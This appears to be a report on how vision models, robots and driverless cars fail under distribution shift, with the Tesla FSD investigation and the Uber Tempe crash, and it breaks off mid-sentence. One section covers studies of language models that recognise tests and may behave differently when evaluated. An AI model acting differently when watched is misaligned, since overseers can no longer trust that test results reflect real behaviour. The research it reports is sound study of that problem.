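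Effective robustness has a related weakness, because it depends on which test counts as "ordinary". *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on photographs from Flickr. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when a Flickr test was used instead. Predicting shifted accuracy from both tests together mostly removed the difference. Part of CLIP's 7 points may therefore come from using ImageNet as the ordinary test.

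It hardly matters to a delivery company whether a model handles snow by generalising or because its training data included snow, but the difference matters for things that are missing from the web. In 2021, CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a classic test, worse than a very simple program that works directly on the pixels. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data and found almost no pictures like those digits. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied collection will cover everything. Companies still run into this problem. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes models trained on social media pictures at industrial scale, which set records on public tests of robustness, but those gains did not consistently carry over to the company's internal tests.

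### What the newest models have overcome

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 55 collections of visual tasks. The table shows some of GPT-6 Astra's scores, where higher is better. The middle column gives the best score from a specialised or earlier general model.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier or specialised model | People |
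|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | – | 95.8 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | – | 94.0 |
| Recognising things in hard pictures | 77.0 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Finding objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

On these tests, the best models no longer struggle to read text or reason about the layout of a flat picture. Large gaps remain in specialised images and exact measurement. When GPT-6 Astra reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from several views, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialised model. Training data may explain some of this, since photographs on the web rarely come with measured distances.

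A model can also do well on one task and poorly on a similar one. In *MarrBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59 out of 100 for outlining glands in a tissue image but 18 for outlining the blocks of text on a page. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40 on the glands and 89 on the text blocks. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) sorted spatial and physical puzzles into families and found that every commercially hosted model it tested had a gap of at least 16 percentage points between its best and worst families. The gap for Claude Opus 5 was 35 points.

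Models can match people on flat pictures but still do worse when they have to act on a scene. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 125 puzzles solved by clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa around a corner in a corridor. People solved 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. Each puzzle came in three versions, and people solved all three 84.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models' failures came mostly from misreading the screen, even when it showed the result of their own last move. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely corrected an early mistake in their written reasoning and often invented evidence for it.

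More data helped here too. The team trained a small model on 55,000 correct solutions, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of the far larger Kimi K3. The test used the same types of puzzle as the training data, with new layouts and objects, so most of this gain comes from training on the types of puzzle in the test. But the model also gained 9.9 points on questions about real indoor videos.

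### Right once or right every time

A robot has to recognise a kerb every time, and ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of that consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam, for the Google DeepMind test *Humanity's First Exam*. They added three close variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture. They ran every version six times on 18 models and calculated the chance that a model would get four attempts at all four versions right.

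| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The newer versions of Astra and Fable are more reliable than the ones they replaced. The questions are also harder for models than everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one leading model answered wrong in mid-2026. People also make mistakes on them. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved.

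GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes were random, it would get 16 out of 16 attempts right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes cluster. Given four attempts at one version, it succeeds at least once 97.9% of the time and every time 97.5% of the time. When it gets a version wrong, it usually fails all four attempts, so asking again would rarely help. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, succeeds at least once 85.4% of the time but every time only 60.9% of the time, so taking the most common of several answers would remove many of its errors.

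Even a repeatable mistake rarely means that a model lacks a whole skill. Among the 12 best models, most question groups with any failures had them on only one version of the question. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11 in 324. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of visual intuition. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Checking one model's answers with a model from another company therefore catches fewer mistakes than one might expect.

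Rewording a simple text question now does little harm to the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% of arithmetic and symbol puzzles right on all 16 attempts. Most of the remaining trouble comes from pictures, and errors of visual perception cause 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning doesn't fix these visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of puzzles it got right on all 16 attempts rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for arithmetic and symbol puzzles, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones.

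Some errors look like shortcuts. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. The robot arms that reached for a bottle of salad dressing that wasn't there made much the same mistake.

### When a model can recognise a test

Large language models can also fail in a way that a simple image classifier cannot, because some can tell that a conversation is a test and may then behave differently. Like the metal token on a chest X-ray, the signs of a test are a cue that is present in one setting and absent in the other. Suppose that a model gives harmful advice in 5% of real conversations and 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in the 80% of tests it does recognise. Testers will then find harmful advice in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of their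 conversations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best, though all three companies have since released stronger ones.

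These figures partly reflect writing style. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores for real coding sessions, and all the models judged Claude's replies the most natural. The researchers also asked the models directly about testing, so the study measures what a model can recognise when prompted, not whether it would notice unprompted or change its behaviour.

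*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when their reasoning mentions a test. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that open-weight models behaved much the same on benchmarks either way, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such mentions made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but nobody has shown that it is generally misleading.

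Developers can make tests more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that remove identifying details from real conversations and have a new model write the next reply. Models then show signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use. Beam's developers compared how often the model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar, except in tests where someone tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

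### What large models add to vehicles and robots

A small detector has to fit a baby goat into its fixed list of labels, while a general model can describe the goat in words and draw on what people have written about goats, such as that they may run off suddenly. Similarly, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances could get the missing concept from a model trained on text about them. This is a promising way to handle rare scenes, because engineers don't have to list them in advance.

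The scores on ordinary scenes are encouraging. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8 on questions about driving scenes, compared with 73.1 for the best specialised or earlier model and 88.1 for people. It also completed 78% of robot navigation tasks, while the other general models completed between 48% and 70%. But these averages don't separate rare scenes from common ones, and answering questions about traffic is easier than driving through it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that 56% of errors about whether something was within reach came from misjudging size or fit. A robot could name a mobility scooter and still misjudge whether there is room to pass it, so it should keep using lidar to measure distance.

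Large models also take time to answer, and a robot keeps moving in the meantime. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1.2 m/s and starts to brake after 0.25 seconds. With a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m to stop. If it started to brake after 6.1 seconds, it would need 8 m.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) measured that delay on a phone. Its model has only 0.46 billion parameters but took 138 seconds to start answering a question about a picture. Dividing the picture into 64 pieces of data instead of 1,088 cut this to 6.1 seconds and lowered the average score on 17 tests only from 62.3 to 61.4. A car can carry a much faster computer than a phone, but the models that score best on unusual scenes are also much larger. Long reasoning adds to the delay. Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852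 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question in Kelly and colleagues' test, which would take 49 seconds at 200 tokens a second. With little reasoning, Neon did about as well, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 16-attempt score fell by 18 points or more. A large model can therefore help a robot decide whether to wait for the goat or take another street, but a faster system has to control the brakes.

Large models often give wrong answers without warning. In Kelly and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The test did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so an expression of doubt may not be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

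An example from Or, who runs a company in this field, shows how such an error could reach the motors of a warehouse robot. A pallet is hidden from view, the map shows a clear aisle, and the model confidently proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions passes "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. According to Or, a separate program should check every proposed movement against the evidence. If the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor and needs 0.95 m to stop, the program should block the movement, however confident the model is.

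## Can a system tell when its input is unfamiliar?

A delivery robot could avoid many failures if it detected that a scene was unlike its training data and then slowed down or called a person. Methods for identifying unfamiliar inputs are known as out-of-distribution detection. Most calculate one number for each input and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold.

It is not obvious which unfamiliar inputs a system should flag. Tamang and colleagues describe a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks different, but a good model should still label it "dog". A fox looks much like a dog, but a model trained to recognize only cats and dogs has no correct label for it and should decline to answer. A detector that measures only how unusual a picture looks might flag the dog in the raincoat but not the fox.

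### Three scores

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. If the model gives label k a score s_k, then

maximum softmax probability = largest e^(s_k) / [e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)].

A system can flag an input as unfamiliar when the model's confidence in its prediction is low. This catches inputs on which the model is undecided, but many networks stay confident on inputs far from their training data.

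The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020, uses the same numbers differently:

energy = −log[e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)].

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, while energy also depends on their size. Suppose one image gets scores of 12, 9 and 2 for three labels, and another gets 4, 1 and −6. The confidence is 95.3% for both, but the energies are −12.05 and −4.05. If familiar images usually have an energy below −10, an energy detector flags the second image, but a confidence detector cannot tell them apart. Energy has a similar weakness to confidence, though. If the leading score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, the energy keeps falling, so the input appears more familiar.

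Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it calculates any label scores. Let z be the features of the new image, μ_k the average features of training images with label k, and Σ a table of how the features vary together. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label:

distance = smallest over k of √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)].

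If the features vary independently, this measures each difference in standard deviations. Suppose pedestrians average 5 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image at (7, 2) is two standard deviations from the average. An image at (6, 3) is closer by ordinary distance, but it is 10 standard deviations from the average on the second feature, so its distance by this measure is about 10.

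Distance from the training data can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the model's features preserve the relevant difference. The model that sorted cats and dogs by colour would probably place a white dog among the cats, where it would not look unusual.

### Hundreds of false alarms for each true one

Suppose that 1 camera frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of these frames and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average

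1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones,

or about 526 false alarms for each true one. At 10 frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds. A robot that stopped for each of them would never deliver a meal.

The 5% false-alarm rate is common. Researchers often compare detectors at the threshold where the detectors accept 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly flag the other 5%. They also report AUC, which does not show the problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

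Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames form two bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUC of 0.99. But to reduce false alarms to one per true alarm, engineers would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only about 21% of unfamiliar frames.

They could instead require three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would leave about 1.5 false alarms for each true one and still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes. But a reflection that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so the real gain is smaller. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence also makes false alarms less disruptive. For example, a robot can slow down slightly at a low threshold and stop only at a high one.

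### Confidence after a shift

Engineers can also use confidence directly, without a separate detector, if the model is well calibrated. To measure calibration, they sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the label scores by a number T. With two labels, a score gap of 4 gives 98% confidence. If the model is right only 88% of the time on images with that gap, setting T to 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%. But engineers choose T using daytime images. If accuracy on images with the same original gap drops to 70% at night, T should be about 4.7, and the engineers cannot know that without labelled night images.

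Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this and other methods on shifted data, including images with increasing amounts of artificial damage. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data, and temperature scaling soon fell behind other methods. Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained networks, performed best overall, and about five networks were often enough. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, as they often do on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not help if they all learned the same shortcut.

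This decay varies between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer image models were better calibrated and generally lost less calibration under shift, especially designs without convolutions. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the leading models of 2026 still often gave wrong answers without expressing doubt, though the test measured what the models wrote rather than their calibration.

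### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose engineers want sets of labels that include the correct one at least 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled images that the model did not train on. For each one, they calculate a strangeness score, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, q. For a new image, the set contains every label whose strangeness is at most q.

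If q is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7%. Suppose the model assigns an image 55% for "clear path", 30% for "pedestrian", 10% for "dog" and 5% for "kerb". The set is then {clear path, pedestrian, dog}, and the robot should slow down because the set includes "pedestrian".

The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, because its strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in those cases the correct label is in the set. In general, with n images and an allowed error rate of α, engineers use the score at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

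This 90% is an average over all scenes. If 2% of scenes contain mobility scooters and the sets are wrong in all of them, the guarantee still holds as long as the sets are right in about 92% of the other scenes. If the model has no label for a mobility scooter, no set can contain the right answer.

The same ranking argument can control false alarms. If a detector flags a new image only when its unfamiliarity score ranks among the top 5% of scores from familiar images, it will wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar images. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 familiar images for comparison. But the method can't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will miss, because that depends on unfamiliar inputs nobody has collected.

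### Conformal prediction when the world changes

The proof requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails if the 99 old images come from summer and the new one from winter. Winter images may have higher strangeness scores, in which case the correct label falls outside the set more than 10% of the time.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) apply importance weights to the old images. This restores the guarantee if engineers know the weights, but in practice they have to estimate them.

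Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid weights by adjusting the sets after each answer. Let α be the target error rate, α_t the rate used at step t, and err_t equal 1 if the set at that step missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Then

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Because α_t can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, these decreases and increases must roughly cancel in the long run. After 10,000 steps, the average error rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of the target, however the data change.

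This guarantee holds without any assumption about the shift, but it covers only the long-run average, so most of the misses could come on the first snowy evening. The method also needs the right answer after each step, so it suits a forecast of electricity demand, which engineers can check within hours, better than a robot that never receives the correct label for a distant shape.

### When no method can learn to detect

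There are theoretical limits on any detector that learns from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and an extended 2024 version, Fang, Li and colleagues examine when such learning is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow. The same guaranteed rate of convergence must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that might occur.

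Detection is not learnable if any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs might occur, because the two can overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar pictures show a blurred shape, and that half the pictures in use are unfamiliar. In one city, every unfamiliar picture shows the same kind of blurred shape. The best detector flags every picture with a blurred shape and errs on 5% of all pictures, whereas accepting them would give errors on 50%. In another city, unfamiliar pictures never show blurred shapes and are easy to recognise, so the best detector accepts blurred shapes and makes no errors. The training data contain only familiar pictures and are the same for both cities, so an algorithm has to use the same rule in both. The best compromise flags 90% of blurred shapes and has an error rate 4.5 percentage points above the best detector's in each city. Training on additional familiar pictures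 would not reduce this gap.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable when the algorithm chooses from a family of detectors with limited flexibility. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but so many that this result offers little practical reassurance.

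Detection can be learned in some settings. If only finitely many distributions of familiar data are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is roughly that one detector can do almost as well as possible both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work for images when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

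In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, any detector may be chosen, and the rate of learning may differ between distributions. A finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar. Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the distributions are smooth enough.

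Detection can still require too much data. If 10 examples cover one direction of variation, covering 2 directions takes about 100 and covering 20 takes about 10^20. These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data are easier than the worst case. That is more plausible for detecting a snowstorm than for detecting a mobility scooter, whose rider looks much like other people on the pavement.

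### Familiar inputs that still go wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some failures. Hodge and colleagues give three examples of road signs that a car developed for Europe could fail to recognise. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work). A rare European sign lies inside that domain but appears in few training images. The third sign is in the training data, but the model never learned it because engineers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one, but no basis for flagging the third.

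Concept shift causes the same difficulty, since an empty British road may look ordinary to the imported American car. The camera image can also look normal when the system is wrong about something out of view, such as the pallet hidden in a warehouse aisle.

Or recommends a separate check on movements, which can catch some of these errors. In its cautious form, the check allows a movement only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. If the warehouse robot estimates that it has 1.2 m of clear floor, give or take 0.3 m, the true distance could be as little as 0.9 m. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop, so the check blocks the movement. Conformal prediction is one way to calculate the margin of error. The check still depends on a realistic range, so it can miss an obstacle that nobody allowed for.

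### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A vehicle also needs to detect when its sensors stop giving usable information. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. For this change, it developed software meant to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver.

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

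By March 2026 the list had grown to nine crashes, including the one death. On 18 March NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that opened the new stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software consistently either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

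The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted a report on it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original software and the updated version. In March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

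NHTSA cannot tell from nine crashes how often the software fails. The true number of such crashes may be higher, because Tesla told the agency that it could not identify them consistently due to limits in its data and labelling. The sample also probably leaves out cases where a warning came in time, because there would have been no crash to investigate. To judge the detector, NHTSA needs to know how often it worked, how often it missed a problem and how often it raised a false alarm.

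NHTSA asked for those counts on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked for the alarm thresholds, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and any conditions the software cannot recognise. It asked about Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they led to more missed detections. In 2024 Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and what tests Tesla had done on drivers' ability to respond. It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to step in.

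According to NHTSA, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 that it said eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". He told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar. He said ordinary radar adds more noise than information and makes the car less safe. The editor replied that suitable radars were already available.

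Radar could help a car detect that its cameras have failed, because glare does not affect radar. If radar detects a vehicle where the cameras show an empty road, one of them must be wrong. But the software then has to choose which sensor to rely on, and false radar echoes can cause needless braking, so Musk's objection has some merit. NHTSA has asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

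Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment on the upgrade in March, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, no reply was public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

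## How does a wrong output become physical harm?

An error caused by glare on a camera has to pass through several stages of software and affect how a machine moves before it can injure someone. In a typical driverless car, sensing turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects. Tracking links each object to its earlier positions and estimates its speed. Prediction estimates where the object will go next, planning chooses a path that avoids it, and control turns that path into steering and braking.

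### From a small error to a collision

Small errors can grow along this chain. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a car misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle in frame after frame, so it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and makes a hazardous left turn.

Suppose the oncoming vehicle is 60 metres away and moving at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. The sensing software processes ten images a second. It places the vehicle 30 cm too far away in the first image, and the error grows by 30 cm with each new image. After half a second the error is only 1.5 metres, but the tracking software calculates speed from changes in position, so it estimates 12 m/s instead of 15. The prediction software then calculates that the vehicle will arrive in about 5 seconds. The planning software therefore starts a turn that takes 4.5 seconds, and the car turns into the vehicle's path.

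If the position errors had pointed in random directions, they would have partly cancelled out. A test that scores each image separately cannot distinguish errors that cancel out from errors that add up, so a low error rate per image does not show how often the car will misjudge a turn.

### What changes when software moves a machine

A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, and can check or ignore it. A driverless car acts on its outputs many times a second. At 65 mph it covers 29 metres in one second, so someone who needs a second to notice an error has 29 metres less in which to brake. A death is also irreversible, unlike the loss of a file that an engineer can restore from a backup.

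Doing nothing may be dangerous too. A drone that stops its motors falls, a robot arm that freezes may still be holding a hot pan, and another driver may run into a car that stops in a fast lane.

Copies of the same software also share its faults. Suppose a scene turns up once in a million miles, and one version of the software always fails in it. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet that scene about once in 83 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet it about every ten days and make the same mistake each time. But a single correction can fix the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers.

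### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the car to test its own automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

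| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
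| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

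Radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and every time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. With no record of her movement, it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software also assumed a typical goal for that label. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would do the same rather than cross in front of the car.

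The right label might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's car could no longer steer around the woman in its path, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software still calculated that it could not prevent the crash, and its design did not let it brake hard just to reduce the impact.

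The pause probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. The software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Immediate braking within both limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30–35 mph. If braking could have increased by 20 m/s² each second, as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

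Volvo's emergency braking could have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with the same model of car and a dummy on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

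The operator was streaming a video on a phone throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat.

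### Which errors came from learning?

The changing labels suggest a blind spot for people pushing bicycles, although one crash is not enough to tell how often the software made this mistake. Unlike a complete blind spot, this one produced a warning sign. The switch from vehicle to bicycle showed that the software could not reliably identify the object, but the car kept going at about 44 mph.

The assumption about crosswalks resembles training-to-deployment mismatch because it did not match the road the software had to drive on. But engineers wrote the assumption into the software, whereas a trained system would have learned it from data. Distribution shift played no clear part. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had seen people cross between junctions and had been trained by the company to expect it.

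The remaining steps were discarding positions, delaying the brakes and switching off Volvo's system, all ordinary design faults that more training data would not have fixed. Uber later corrected them all and ran a newer version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Because Uber's engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent, the result shows that the faults mattered but not how the new software would handle another unfamiliar scene.

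### Limiting where the system works

Engineers also build safeguards meant to prevent injuries when the software is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these safeguards are necessary because no amount of testing and verification before use can fully account for distribution shift.

An operational design domain limits the conditions in which a system may operate, which narrows the deployment distribution Q rather than widening the training distribution P, as collecting more data would. In Tempe, Uber allowed its system to drive only on mapped urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, in any lighting but not in heavy rain or snow.

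This layer works only if a person or the software notices when conditions fall outside the domain. Uber's software enforced only the limits of the map and relied on the operator to judge the weather. Fog can also form during a trip, and Tesla's late or missing warnings show that software may not detect it in time.

A domain also lists only the conditions that engineers thought of. The Tempe crash happened inside Uber's domain, on a dry, lit and mapped road, at a permitted speed. A rule against driving on roads where people cross between junctions would have excluded most city streets.

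### Sensors that fail together

Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 times. But suppose that most of the errors happen in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Each sensor misses half of all obstacles in fog and 0.5% in clear air, so its overall rate is still about 1%. The chance that both miss the same obstacle is now

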